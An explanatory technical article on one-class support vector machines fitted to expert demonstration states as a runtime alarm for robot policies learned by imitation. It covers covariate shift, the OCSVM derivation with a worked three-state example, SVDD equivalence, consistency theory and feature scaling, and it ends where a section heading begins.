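# One-class support estimation from expert demonstrations as a warning system for learned robot policies

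## Why a policy learned from demonstrations needs a boundary

A robot can learn a task by copying someone who already does it well, which roboticists call imitation learning or learning from demonstrations. The resulting program, or policy, tends to behave sensibly in situations that resemble the demonstrations, but there is no particular reason to expect it to do so elsewhere. One-class support estimation uses the demonstrations alone to estimate where the familiar situations end, so that an alarm can go off as the robot leaves them. Researchers at UC Berkeley applied it to learned robot policies in 2016 and 2018.

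The running example here is a simulated task from *Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2018). A robot arm with seven joints has to push a cylinder across a table to a goal. Two zones on the table are forbidden to both the arm and the cylinder. The expert avoids these zones, but the robot has no map of them, gets no penalty for touching them, and receives no input that marks them. The cylinder starts in a different place each time, so replaying one good recording would not work.

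### Copying the expert

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment. In this task it contains the joint angles, the joint velocities, and the positions of the cylinder, the arm's tip and the goal. The action u is what the robot does next, which here is a change of pose. A policy π is a rule that takes a state and returns an action.

Behaviour cloning is the plainest way to get a policy out of demonstrations. The expert performs the task N times while a computer records every state together with the action the expert took there. Someone then fits a neural network to those pairs by making this average as small as possible:

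(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ ℓ(π(xₜ), uₜ)

This is ordinary regression, in which the outer sum runs over demonstrations, the inner sum runs over time steps, and ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's, for example by straight-line distance.

The sum should cover the policy's error on the states the robot reaches when the policy is in charge, but those states depend on the policy, which does not exist until training is over. Lee and colleagues write down that objective, note that it is hard to optimise directly, and replace the robot's states with the expert's. This makes the problem easy to solve, but it also creates a risk because the robot may reach states that the expert did not.

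### How small errors carry the robot away

Suppose the arm pushes the cylinder a few millimetres too far to the left, slightly outside the positions in the demonstrations. The network still returns an action, as it does for any input, but no training example constrained that action, so the next push is likely to be somewhat worse. A few pushes later, the cylinder may be heading for a forbidden zone along a route the expert never took. The demonstrations contain no correction for this because the expert never needed one. This difference between the states the expert visited and the states the learned policy visits is called covariate shift.

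Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded the number of mistakes a learned policy can be expected to make. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε on the expert's states, and a run lasts T steps. If mistakes did not affect later states, a run would contain about Tε of them on average. But a single mistake can put the robot in an unfamiliar state, and it may then keep making mistakes until the run ends. The chance of a first mistake is at most about Tε, and up to T mistakes can follow, which gives a bound of T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later states. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the error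 does grow with the square of T.

It is still a worst case. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that imitation problems vary a lot in difficulty, and that the benchmarks popular at the time were all easy enough for plain behaviour cloning to solve. A good benchmark score was therefore weak evidence that a method had eliminated drift.

In one respect, the theory for robot arms is worse than the 2010 bound. Counting mistakes makes sense for discrete actions, like button presses, but a continuous action is always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that with continuous actions the error during a run can be exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than the error on the expert's states, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. They prove this with two systems, each with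 its own expert, that the learner cannot tell apart from the demonstrations. A policy that closely copies the expert's behaviour will destabilise one of them, and the learner cannot find out which.

The result concerns smooth policies that return one fixed action per state, possibly with uniform noise added, on specially constructed problems. Simchowitz and colleagues also find three ways around it: committing to several actions at a time (action chunking), generating actions with a diffusion model, or collecting demonstrations that are well spread out. The first two are now common in robot learning, which may partly explain why cloned policies work as well as they do, but they do not remove the problem. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) observes that diffusion policies and their relatives still often behave unpredictably outside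 their training data. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a misaligned grasp as a typical small error that leads to observations the policy was not trained on.

One practical consequence is easy to miss. Laskey (2018), in *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics*, splits a policy's error during a run into two terms. For behaviour cloning the split is:

error on the robot's states = (error on the robot's states − error on the expert's states) + error on the expert's states

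Testing the policy on held-out demonstrations measures only the last term. The bracketed term, the covariate shift, cannot be observed until the robot runs. A policy can therefore pass every offline test and still push the cylinder into a forbidden zone, which is a reason to check during the run.

### Why the policy's confidence does not settle it

A drop in the policy's confidence would be a simpler warning signal than a boundary, but it is not always available or reliable. The cloned policy in the cylinder task returns only an action. Networks that choose among discrete options do assign a probability to each, but *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that in ReLU networks, a very common type, the leading option's probability is almost always high far from the training data. A ReLU network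 is piecewise linear, and far enough out in almost any direction it stays within one linear piece. The gaps between the options' scores then grow steadily and the leading option's probability approaches one, so confidence can increase with distance from the training data.

Another idea is to train several policies on overlapping parts of the data and watch for disagreement. Laskey objects to this for the same reason as to confidence scores. Disagreement and confidence are both properties of the fitted model, which reflects the states it learned from and stays the same when the robot drifts into different ones. Policies that share most of their training data can also extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Laskey cites an earlier finding by Burbidge, Rowland and King that choosing queries by committee disagreement can do worse than choosing them at random when training and test data differ.

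Uncertainty can still be useful. Römer and colleagues use the spread of a policy's proposed actions as one of two warning signals, alongside a measure of how unfamiliar the observation is. But in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) describe uncertainty estimation in imitation learning as an open problem and say that the best-performing learning algorithms do not include it. They prefer a separate monitor that examines the data instead of the policy, as support estimation does.

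### Visited, safe and competent

The support is the set of states the expert has a non-zero chance of visiting, S = {x : p(x; π*) > 0}, where π* is the expert's policy and p(x; π*) is the probability density of the expert's states, averaged over the time steps of a run. Laskey also describes it as the smallest-volume region containing all of the expert's probability, which is closer to what a classifier can approximate. The recorded demonstration states are a finite sample from S, so S also includes states between them that the expert might visit on another run.

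People easily confuse S with two other sets. The first, K, contains the physically safe states, in which neither the arm nor the cylinder touches a forbidden zone. The second, C, contains the states where the learned policy's action is good enough for the run to succeed.

- S lies inside K if the expert never enters an unsafe state. Lee and colleagues make this an explicit assumption: p(x; π*) = 0 for every unsafe x. It can fail. In a driving simulation of Laskey's, the expert was a planning program with limited foresight that crashed 5.4 times per lap on average. A classifier fitted to everything that expert did would count some crashes as familiar.
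- K does not lie inside S. A cylinder resting in an empty corner of the table is perfectly safe, and the expert may never have put it there. Outside S there is no evidence of safety, which is different from evidence of danger.
- S and C overlap, and neither contains the other. Lee and colleagues note that their networks could not match the expert exactly, so errors occur on familiar states too. In the other direction, a policy sometimes copes with a situation that no demonstration covered.
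- K does not lie inside C. The cylinder can be well clear of a forbidden zone while the policy is about to push it straight in.

A support alarm therefore measures safety and competence only indirectly. It is informative about safety to the extent that the expert was careful, and about competence to the extent that the policy imitates the expert well inside S and performs poorly outside it.

The region a classifier estimates from finite data also differs from S. The safety guarantee that Lee and colleagues prove for their method requires the *estimated* support to exclude the unsafe states, and a careful expert does not ensure that. If the demonstrations pass close to a forbidden zone on both sides, a smooth boundary drawn around them can include the zone.

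### Why the classifier has only one class

Römer and colleagues give two reasons why it is often impractical to train an ordinary two-class classifier on successful and failed runs. Producing failures on purpose endangers the robot and its surroundings, and the range of possible failures is too large for anyone to label in advance. In the cylinder task, someone would have to drive the cylinder into both zones from many directions, and the classifier would still have no examples of, say, the arm jamming the cylinder against the goal marker. Even when failures are easy to produce, training can require many trajectories. Rolland and colleagues describe an earlier system that collected its own failure data by having the robot reset itself, and it needed around 2,000 trajectories.

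One-class classification uses only examples of normal behaviour. Rolland and colleagues argue that this suits imitation learning unusually well, because the ways to deviate are unbounded and the demonstrations used to train the policy already define what is normal.

With only one class, training error alone cannot guide the fit, because a classifier that accepts every state makes no mistakes on the demonstrations but is useless as an alarm. Support estimation therefore looks for a small region that still contains nearly all the demonstration states. The user decides how many to leave out, since a few may be flukes.

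With this design, the classifier learns nothing about consequences, so it can rate a harmless new situation and a dangerous one as equally unusual.

### Measuring similarity with the Gaussian kernel

To draw a boundary around the demonstration states, the classifier needs a numerical notion of two states being alike. Both Laskey and Lee and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2σ²))

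Here ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers, and σ is the kernel width. Identical states score 1, and the score falls to about 0.61 at a distance of one σ, 0.14 at two σ, and 0.01 at three σ. A demonstration state therefore helps place nearby states inside the estimated region but has almost no influence a few widths away. This lets the region take an irregular shape, such as two corridors passing either side of a forbidden zone.

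Many papers and software packages write the same kernel as exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), with γ = 1/(2σ²), so a larger γ means a narrower kernel, and doubling σ divides γ by four. Lee and colleagues used γ = 5 for the cylinder task, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.32. How narrow that is depends on the units of the state, because the kernel treats a difference of one radian in a joint exactly like a difference of one metre in the cylinder's position unless someone rescales them.

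### The method in four steps

1. Fit a one-class classifier to the demonstration states. The classifier here is the one-class support vector machine (OCSVM), which adds up weighted similarities to some of the demonstration states and subtracts a threshold.
2. Set the kernel width, typically by refitting with several values and checking each fit on expert runs kept out of the training data.
3. Read the decision value g(x) at every state while the robot runs. It is positive inside the estimated support and negative outside, and a small positive value suggests that the boundary is near.
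4. Respond when the value falls too low. The robot can stop, ask the expert for help, or try to steer back towards higher values, which in the cylinder simulation cut collisions by 83% but left more runs unfinished.

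## Fitting a one-class support vector machine to demonstration states

### A small region that holds most of the probability

The small region that support estimation looks for has a precise definition. Suppose the expert's states follow a probability distribution P, and choose a fraction β, say 0.95. Of all the regions C that hold at least that much probability, a minimum-volume set is one with the smallest volume. The quantile function gives that volume for each β:

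U(β) = inf { volume(C) : P(C) ≥ β }

When β = 1, the minimum-volume set is essentially the support S. When β is slightly below 1, the set leaves out the states the expert visits least. If P has a density, the set is (apart from ties) the region where the density exceeds some level.

Because P is unknown and searching every possible region is infeasible, Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, simplify the problem in two ways. They consider only regions where a weighted sum of kernels exceeds a threshold, and they replace volume with the length of a weight vector, which is much easier to minimise. The user sets ν, roughly the fraction of states to leave out, which corresponds to 1 − β. The same five researchers acknowledge in a shorter paper, *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues,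 1999), that "small" in this sense depends on the kernel. The minimum-volume set therefore motivates the method, but it took several more years to determine whether the method finds that set.

### Separating the states from the origin

A kernel such as the Gaussian corresponds to a feature map Φ, which sends each state to a vector in another space so that k(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩. For the Gaussian kernel, that space has infinitely many dimensions, but the algorithm doesn't have to compute Φ because it uses only inner products, which the kernel gives directly.

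With a Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) = 1, so every state's image lies on the unit sphere around the origin. k(x, x′) is also always positive, so any two images are less than 90 degrees apart. A flat surface (a hyperplane) can therefore always separate the images of the demonstration states from the origin. The hyperplane cuts a cap off the sphere, and moving it away from the origin makes the cap smaller. A state far from every demonstration has an image nearly perpendicular to all the demonstration images, so it falls on the origin's side.

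Schölkopf and colleagues trace the idea to a 1963 algorithm by Vapnik and Lerner, which also separated data from the origin. It drew its hyperplane in the original space, where many datasets cannot be separated from the origin, and it could not tolerate outliers. They suggest these two limitations may be why the approach went unused for more than three decades.

Their version, for m demonstration states, is this optimisation problem, known as the primal:

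minimise over w, ξ and ρ:  ½‖w‖² + (1/(νm)) Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ

subject to:  ⟨w, Φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ  and  ξᵢ ≥ 0  for every i

The vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane, and ρ is the offset, so the hyperplane's distance from the origin is ρ/‖w‖. The −ρ term favours a large offset, while ½‖w‖² stops the optimiser from increasing ρ just by making w longer. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which state i falls short of the hyperplane. Each unit of slack adds 1/(νm) to the objective, so a small ν means a large penalty for leaving states out.

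### From the primal to the weights

The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier to each constraint. Let αᵢ ≥ 0 belong to the first constraint for state i and ηᵢ ≥ 0 to the second. Setting the derivatives with respect to w, ρ and ξᵢ to zero gives three conditions:

- w = Σᵢ αᵢ Φ(xᵢ), so w is a weighted sum of the images.
- Σᵢ αᵢ = 1, so it is in fact a weighted average.
- αᵢ + ηᵢ = 1/(νm), so no state can have a weight above 1/(νm).

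Substituting these back removes w, ρ and the slacks and leaves the dual problem:

minimise over α:  ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to:  0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νm)  and  Σᵢ αᵢ = 1

The fit minimises half the squared length of w, so it finds the weighted average of the images that is closest to the origin. Large weights on two similar states make w longer, because their kernel value is near 1. The fit therefore tends to put less weight on states in crowded areas and more on isolated states and those at the edges of the data.

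The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Platt and colleagues solve it by adjusting two weights at a time, since changing only one would break the constraint that the weights sum to 1. The solver computes the kernel sum Σⱼ αⱼ k(xⱼ, xᵢ) for each state xᵢ in the pair. It then moves weight from the state with the larger sum to the one with the smaller sum until the sums are equal or a weight reaches its limit, and repeats this with another pair.

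The decision value at a new state x is the kernel sum there, minus the offset:

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ

ρ equals the kernel sum at any demonstration state whose weight is strictly between 0 and 1/(νm), because such a state lies exactly on the boundary. Far from all the demonstrations, every kernel value approaches 0, so g(x) approaches −ρ, its lower bound.

### Which states become support vectors

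A demonstration state with positive weight is a support vector. The solution sorts the states by weight:

- αᵢ = 0: the state is inside the estimated support or on its boundary. Deleting it would not change the fitted function, provided the others keep the same cap.
- 0 < αᵢ < 1/(νm): the state is on the boundary, with g(xᵢ) = 0.
- αᵢ = 1/(νm): the state is on the boundary or outside. Every state left outside is in this group.

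Two facts about ν follow by counting. Every state outside has weight 1/(νm), and the weights sum to 1, so there can be at most νm of them. And because no weight exceeds 1/(νm), it takes at least νm support vectors to reach a total of 1. Schölkopf and colleagues state the full result, often called the ν-property, for any solution with ρ ≠ 0 (with a Gaussian kernel ρ is always positive):

1. ν is an upper bound on the fraction of training states outside the boundary.
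2. ν is a lower bound on the fraction of training states that are support vectors.
3. If the states are independent draws from a distribution without discrete components, and the kernel is analytic and not constant, then with probability 1 both fractions converge to ν as the number of states grows.

On small datasets, the fractions of outliers and support vectors can differ substantially from ν. In one of their two-dimensional toy problems, with ν = 0.1, 3% of the points fell outside and 24% were support vectors. In another, with ν = 0.5, 43% fell outside and 54% were support vectors.

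The cap also limits how much one bad recording can distort the fit. With 1,000 states and ν = 0.1, no state can have a weight above 0.01, however strange it is. Schölkopf and colleagues added labels to the inputs for a set of handwritten digit images, then ranked the images by decision value. Most of the 20 lowest-ranked images were odd-looking or mislabelled. Someone assembling demonstrations could use the same ranking to find recordings worth checking, though a rare but correct manoeuvre would also rank low.

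### Three states on a line

A small example that can be solved by hand shows what the weights do. Suppose the only demonstration states are 0, 1 and 4 on a line, and γ = 1, so that k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²). States 0 and 1 have similarity e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368. State 4 has almost no similarity to the others, about 0.0001 to state 1 and 0.0000001 to state 0.

With ν = 0.5 the cap is 1/(0.5 × 3) ≈ 0.667. Suppose for the moment that no weight reaches it and that all three states are on the boundary. Their kernel sums are then equal. Ignoring the tiny similarities to state 4, and writing a for the weight shared by states 0 and 1 and c for the weight of state 4, the equations are:

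1.368a = ρ,  c = ρ,  2a + c = 1

They give ρ ≈ 0.406, a ≈ 0.297 and c ≈ 0.406. All the weights are positive and below the cap, so the assumption was right and this is the solution.

With ν = 0.9, the cap on each weight falls to 1/(0.9 × 3) ≈ 0.370, which is below the 0.406 required to keep state 4 on the boundary. State 4 therefore gets a weight of 0.370, and the other two states split the remaining 0.630 equally, which raises the offset to 1.368 × 0.315 ≈ 0.431. The classifier now rejects state 4, because g(4) ≈ 0.370 − 0.431 ≈ −0.06.

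| | ν = 0.5 | ν = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each weight | 0.667 | 0.370 |
| Weights of states 0, 1, 4 | 0.297, 0.297, 0.406 | 0.315, 0.315, 0.370 |
| Offset ρ | 0.406 | 0.431 |
| g(0) and g(1) | 0 | 0 |
| g(4) | 0 | −0.060 |
| g(0.5), between two demonstrations | +0.056 | +0.060 |
| g(2), in the gap | −0.284 | −0.302 |

Raising ν has no effect here until it reaches about 0.82, where the cap drops below 0.406. Someone tuning ν on a handful of states may therefore see no change over a wide range of values and then suddenly lose a state. Adding a fourth demonstration state at 0.5 would not change the ν = 0.5 fit either, because that point is already inside the boundary and would have zero weight.

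In the ν = 0.5 column, the classifier accepts state 4, but the decision value is already −0.004 at 4.1. The estimated support is therefore the interval from 0 to 1 plus, for practical purposes, a single point. This happens to any demonstration state that has no neighbours within a few kernel widths. Such a state must have positive weight, since otherwise its kernel sum would be close to zero and it would be far outside the support. But a state with positive weight can never have a positive decision value, so the peak it creates can at most reach the boundary. One unusual demonstration therefore adds almost nothing to the region in which the robot can move without an alarm, unless its states are close enough together, relative to the kernel width, to raise one another's kernel sums.

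### The smallest enclosing sphere gives the same boundary

Tax and Duin approached the problem from a different direction with support vector data description (SVDD), which puts the smallest possible sphere around the data. Chaudhuri, Sadek and colleagues (2018), in *The Trace Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description*, write it out. With centre a and radius R, the problem is to minimise R² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0. In the original state space a sphere can enclose a lot of empty room, so in practice the sphere goes around the images Φ(xᵢ) instead. The dual is then:

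maximise over α:  Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to:  0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C  and  Σᵢ αᵢ = 1

With a Gaussian kernel k(xᵢ, xᵢ) is always 1, so the first sum is the constant 1. Maximising the rest is the same as minimising the OCSVM's double sum, and with C = 1/(νm) the two methods produce identical weights. Their scores match too. Expanding the squared distance from the centre to Φ(x) and subtracting it from R² leaves

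R² − ‖Φ(x) − a‖² = 2g(x)

In the three-state example with ν = 0.9, the squared radius is about 0.547 and state 4 is at a squared distance of about 0.668. The difference is −0.120, twice the one-class SVM's decision value of −0.060. A robotics paper that uses SVDD with a Gaussian kernel therefore uses the classifier described here under a different name. The equivalence fails for kernels where k(x, x) varies between states, such as the ordinary inner product.

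### What happens with more and more data

The ν-property describes how many states fall outside the region but not which ones. A method could therefore leave out the right fraction and still draw a region much larger than necessary. *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms* (Vert and Vert, 2006) describes whether one-class SVMs avoid this problem as an open question at the time, and resolves it under certain conditions.

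They use an equivalent form of the problem in which a fixed constant λ takes the place of ν, and the boundary is where a fitted function f equals 1. In the notation used here, f(x) = 1 + g(x)/ρ. As the number of states grows, f converges in mean square to a truncated copy of the expert's density p:

f(x) → p(x)/(2λ) where p(x) ≤ 2λ, and f(x) → 1 where p(x) > 2λ

Where the expert goes rarely, the function ends up proportional to how rarely. Where the expert goes often, it is flat.

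It follows that for any level μ between 0 and 2λ (with 2λ below the density's maximum), the excess mass of the region where f(x) ≥ μ/(2λ) approaches that of the true region, where p(x) ≥ μ. Vert and Vert use excess mass, which is a region's probability minus μ times its volume, to measure the quality of the estimate. The true region has the highest possible excess mass.

The theorem has several conditions:

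- The states are independent draws from one distribution.
- That distribution has a bounded density on a bounded region.
- λ stays fixed while the kernel width σ shrinks towards zero, slowly enough that a neighbourhood of size σ still collects more and more states.

The theorem covers thresholds on f below 1, which correspond to slightly negative values of g, but not the commonly used boundary g(x) = 0, where f equals 1. The limit of f is 1 across the whole high-density region, so a small estimation error can move the crossing point at that boundary a long way. Schölkopf and colleagues bound the probability that a new draw from the same distribution lands outside the region by some margin, and similarly conclude that the threshold for new data should be lower than ρ.

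Convergence can also be extremely slow. For a density that meets a mild smoothness condition, Vert and Vert's bound on the squared error shrinks roughly as m^(−2/(4+3d)), where d is the number of coordinates in the state. With two coordinates, halving the bound takes 32 times as much data. With 20, roughly the size of the state in the cylinder task, it takes about four billion times as much. This is an upper bound, so the error on real data may shrink much faster, but the theorem guarantees little for a few thousand states in 20 dimensions.

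The cylinder task also violates the density condition. Its state includes both the joint angles and the position of the arm's tip, which the angles determine. The states therefore lie on a surface with zero volume in the full space, so their distribution has no density there. The OCSVM still runs and may produce a sensible region, which Schölkopf and colleagues count as an advantage over density estimation, but the consistency theorem no longer applies.

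### A few trajectories are not thousands of independent states

Independence is probably the hardest of these conditions to defend for robot data. Laskey makes the usual assumption that the probability of the next state depends on the current state and action, so consecutive states are very similar. Suppose an expert gives 20 demonstrations of 100 steps each. This produces 2,000 recorded states, but the cylinder started in only 20 places. Picking one time step at random from each demonstration would give 20 independent draws from the averaged density p(x; π*). The other 1,980 states add detail about those 20 routes but give much less information about other routes the expert might have taken.

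The parameter ν limits the fraction of training states outside the boundary even if the states are not independent. However, the excluded states can be concentrated in a few demonstrations. With ν = 0.05, up to 100 of the 2,000 states can be outside, the number in one full demonstration. If one of the 20 demonstrations takes an unusual route around a forbidden zone, the classifier could exclude all of it, and the robot would then trigger an alarm by correctly copying the expert. Recording at a fixed rate also produces many nearly identical states where the expert moves slowly and few where the expert moves fast, so states from the fast parts of the task are likely to be excluded first.

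The same correlation can spoil a test of the fitted classifier. If a random tenth of the states is held out, each one usually has close neighbours in the training set from a moment earlier and a moment later, so the classifier will accept nearly all of them. Holding out whole demonstrations gives a more realistic estimate of how often a new expert run would set off the alarm. That estimate is noisy when there are only a few demonstrations, and recording the same ones at a higher frequency does not reduce the noise.

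### Other ways to estimate the region with kernels

A kernel density estimate places an equal bump on every demonstration state and averages them:

p̂(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ k(xᵢ, x), up to a normalising constant

Thresholding a kernel density estimate of the demonstration states gives a region. Schölkopf and colleagues show that their method reduces to this as ν approaches 1, because the cap on each weight falls to 1/m and the weights can then sum to 1 only if they are all equal. In the three-state example, equal weights give states 0 and 1 kernel sums of 0.456 each and state 4 a sum of 0.333, so any threshold between those values rejects state 4.

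The density estimate needs no optimisation, and it ranks states by familiarity both inside and outside the region, but each evaluation uses every demonstration state. Estimating a density everywhere is also harder than deciding whether a state is inside a region, which is all the alarm requires. Schölkopf and colleagues follow Vapnik's advice not to solve a more general problem than the one at hand. This is a reasonable argument for the OCSVM, but it does not prove that the OCSVM gives better alarms on a particular robot. A thresholded density estimate is simple enough to include in any comparison.

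The spectral estimators of De Vito, Rosasco and co-authors aim at the support itself and largely ignore how often the expert visits each part of it. They take the subspace spanned by the images of the demonstration states and ask how much of Φ(x) lies in it. Without regularisation, the squared length of the projection is

F(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

where k(x) lists the similarities between x and the m demonstration states, and K is the table of similarities among those states. F(x) is 1 at every demonstration state, including a lone one like state 4, and falls towards 0 far away. A practical version damps the small eigenvalues of K to keep noise from dominating and accepts states where F(x) is close enough to 1. This suits a task in which a rare manoeuvre is as legitimate as a common one. It also makes the estimator more trusting of flukes, and the theory calls for kernels with a sharper peak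 than the Gaussian.

### Computing cost

Training is the step that requires the most computation. The dual uses the similarity between every pair of states, so a full table for m states has m² entries. At eight bytes per entry, the table takes 32 megabytes for 2,000 states and 80 gigabytes for 100,000. Solving for two weights at a time avoids storing the table, but the solver still computes many of its entries, and training time typically grows at least as fast as m².

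Computing g(x) at run time takes one kernel evaluation per support vector, and each evaluation takes time proportional to the number of coordinates. By the ν-property, at least a fraction ν of the training states are support vectors, so 100,000 states and ν = 0.1 give at least 10,000. In 20 dimensions, each check then requires at least 200,000 squared differences and 10,000 exponentials. An ordinary processor can run this check many times a second, so the monitor is unlikely to be the slowest part of a robot that also processes camera images.

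Lowering ν reduces the minimum number of support vectors, νm, but makes the boundary bend further to include unusual states. Thinning the recordings first is often better, because dropping nearly identical consecutive states reduces m and loses little information. However, thinning also changes which parts of the task are densely sampled.

For larger datasets, the Nyström method approximates the table of similarities using a small number r of landmark points. Chaudhuri and colleagues use the centres of r clusters as landmarks and replace the m × m table with the product GGᵀ, where G has m rows and r columns. With 100,000 states and 500 landmarks, G holds 50 million numbers instead of 10 billion. They use the approximation to choose the kernel width, with only five landmarks in most cases, and report applying it to datasets of two million observations. The same approximation can speed up the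 classifier itself. If a linear one-class SVM is fitted to the r landmark coordinates of each state, a check takes about the same time however many demonstrations there are. Five landmarks would probably be far too few for a boundary with any detail. Fitting a separate classifier at each time step also reduces the total number of table entries by a factor of T, from (NT)² to TN².

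## Choosing which states and features to fit

A one-class SVM learns about a task only from the numbers in each recorded state. The choice of those numbers, their units and the recordings they come from therefore determines much of what the model classifies as familiar. Tuning ν or the kernel width afterwards can only partly correct a poor choice.

### Units act as weights

The Gaussian kernel sums squared differences over all coordinates, so a coordinate's unit affects how much it counts. With γ = 5, the value from the cylinder task, and positions in metres, two states that differ only in that the cylinder is 5 cm further left have a similarity of exp(−5 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.99, nearly that of identical states. A difference of 0.5 radians per second in one joint's velocity gives 0.29. If the cylinder's position in a camera image is added, a difference of three pixels gives about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, so the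 pixel coordinates dominate the kernel. Yet the 5 cm shift could take the cylinder into a forbidden zone, and the three-pixel difference could be camera noise.

The usual fix is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation over the demonstration states. FIDeL, a camera-based failure detector by Rolland and colleagues, similarly divides each image feature by its standard deviation across demonstrations at the same moment of the task. A coordinate that barely changed during the demonstrations has a tiny standard deviation, so dividing by it turns sensor noise into large distances. Setting a minimum for the divisor prevents this.

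A standard deviation also reflects how much the expert varied, which may have little to do with how much a deviation matters. If the cylinder starts anywhere along a 40 cm strip, the standard deviation of its starting position is about 12 cm, which could be wider than the gap between two forbidden zones. Someone who knows the task may do better by dividing each coordinate by the smallest error that would cause trouble.

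Angles need separate treatment because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same orientation but far apart as numbers. In *Robotic Handling of Compliant Food Objects by Robust Learning from Demonstration*, Misimi, Olofsson and colleagues (2023) taught a robot to grasp lettuces and avoided this problem by describing each lettuce's orientation with a cosine and a sine. But two such pairs can be at most 2 apart, so if the lengths in the same state were in millimetres, moving the lettuce 25 mm would count for more than turning it 180 degrees.

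Scaling matters less for some other detectors. Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, saw no gain from normalising their data. They used autoencoders, networks that compress recent sensor readings and reconstruct them, and treated a poor reconstruction as a warning sign. Each signal had its own alarm threshold, so the method did not compare newtons with metres. They did rescale each signal when they wanted one combined score for live tests, which is the kind of score an OCSVM always produces.

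### Too many features, or one too few

Lee and colleagues removed the joint angles before fitting the classifier to the cylinder task, because they found that the OCSVM often required much more data when the state included extraneous features. If the cylinder, the arm's tip and the goal are counted as three coordinates each, this cut the state from 23 numbers to 16.

An arm with seven joints can hold its tip in one place with its elbow in many positions. If the features include the joint angles, an ordinary push can be far from every demonstration just because the elbow is in a new position. Suppose the seven angles are standardised and vary independently of each other and of everything relevant. Two random states then have an average squared distance of 2 per angle, or 14 for all seven. With σ = 1, that distance multiplies their similarity by exp(−7) ≈ 0.0009, even if all the other coordinates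 agree exactly. A wider kernel would compensate, but it would also make differences in the relevant coordinates harder to detect, and distances become less informative in high dimensions.

Dropping the angles carries a risk in this task because the forbidden zones apply to the arm as well as the cylinder. Even if the tip and the cylinder are both in familiar places, another part of the arm could be somewhere the expert never put it, and the classifier could not detect this. The 83% fall in collisions suggests that this was not a common problem in the simulation.

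Leaving out contact force is a more serious problem in many tasks. *Learning When to See and When to Feel* (2026) gives the example of plugging in a connector, where a plug resting on the socket looks almost the same as one that is fully seated. Force and torque readings clearly show misalignment, friction and successful seating. A classifier fitted to camera data or positions alone could classify a jammed plug as familiar.

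Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MAIA*, tested how much force readings help predict failures on a real arm with a wrist force sensor. Their system predicts upcoming images and forces, and a small network then estimates whether something will go wrong in the next 50 control steps. They retrained it with inputs removed and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate on abnormal stretches and the acceptance rate on normal ones, and is 0.5 for guessing.

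| Inputs | Insertion | Wiping | Moving along a constrained path | All 13 training tasks | Five new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.709 | 0.684 | 0.724 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| Images and planned actions | 0.764 | 0.604 | 0.669 | 0.665 | 0.648 |
| Images, planned actions and force | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.763 | 0.765 | 0.710 |

The first three columns cover training tasks only. On new pressing tasks and new tasks with hinged or sliding objects, the full system scored about the same as images alone. The network also learned from labelled anomalies, so the experiment shows how much information the sensors provide, but an OCSVM might extract less of it.

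Force helps only if it is reasonably steady in normal operation. Grambow and colleagues' autoencoder reliably detected a misaligned plug, but in a polishing task it could not detect the wrong sandpaper or a displaced part. They attribute this to normal polishing forces, which vary a lot compared with the changes these faults cause. They also found no clear link between the cause of a failure and the signals that revealed it, so intuition is not a very safe guide to which sensor will catch which fault. When an object was displaced, for instance, the poor reconstructions were often in signals other than position. For a connector in the wrong place, their hardest cabling fault, the best result came from using all the signals together, namely position, force, velocity, gripper state and time since the start.

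This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, but an autoencoder can learn which signals move together, whereas the Gaussian kernel gives every coordinate a fixed weight. Learning does not guarantee a sensible weighting, though. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that its learned scores sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and made less use of the camera features.

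Held-out expert runs reveal only false alarms, so they are not enough to choose the features. Removing a coordinate brings states closer together, so at a fixed kernel width new expert runs tend to look more familiar, whether the coordinate was irrelevant or vital. A more useful check is to list the known hazards and ask, for each one, whether a safe state and a dangerous state could have the same feature values. If they could, the features lack the information needed to distinguish those states.

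### How the start of a run can disappear

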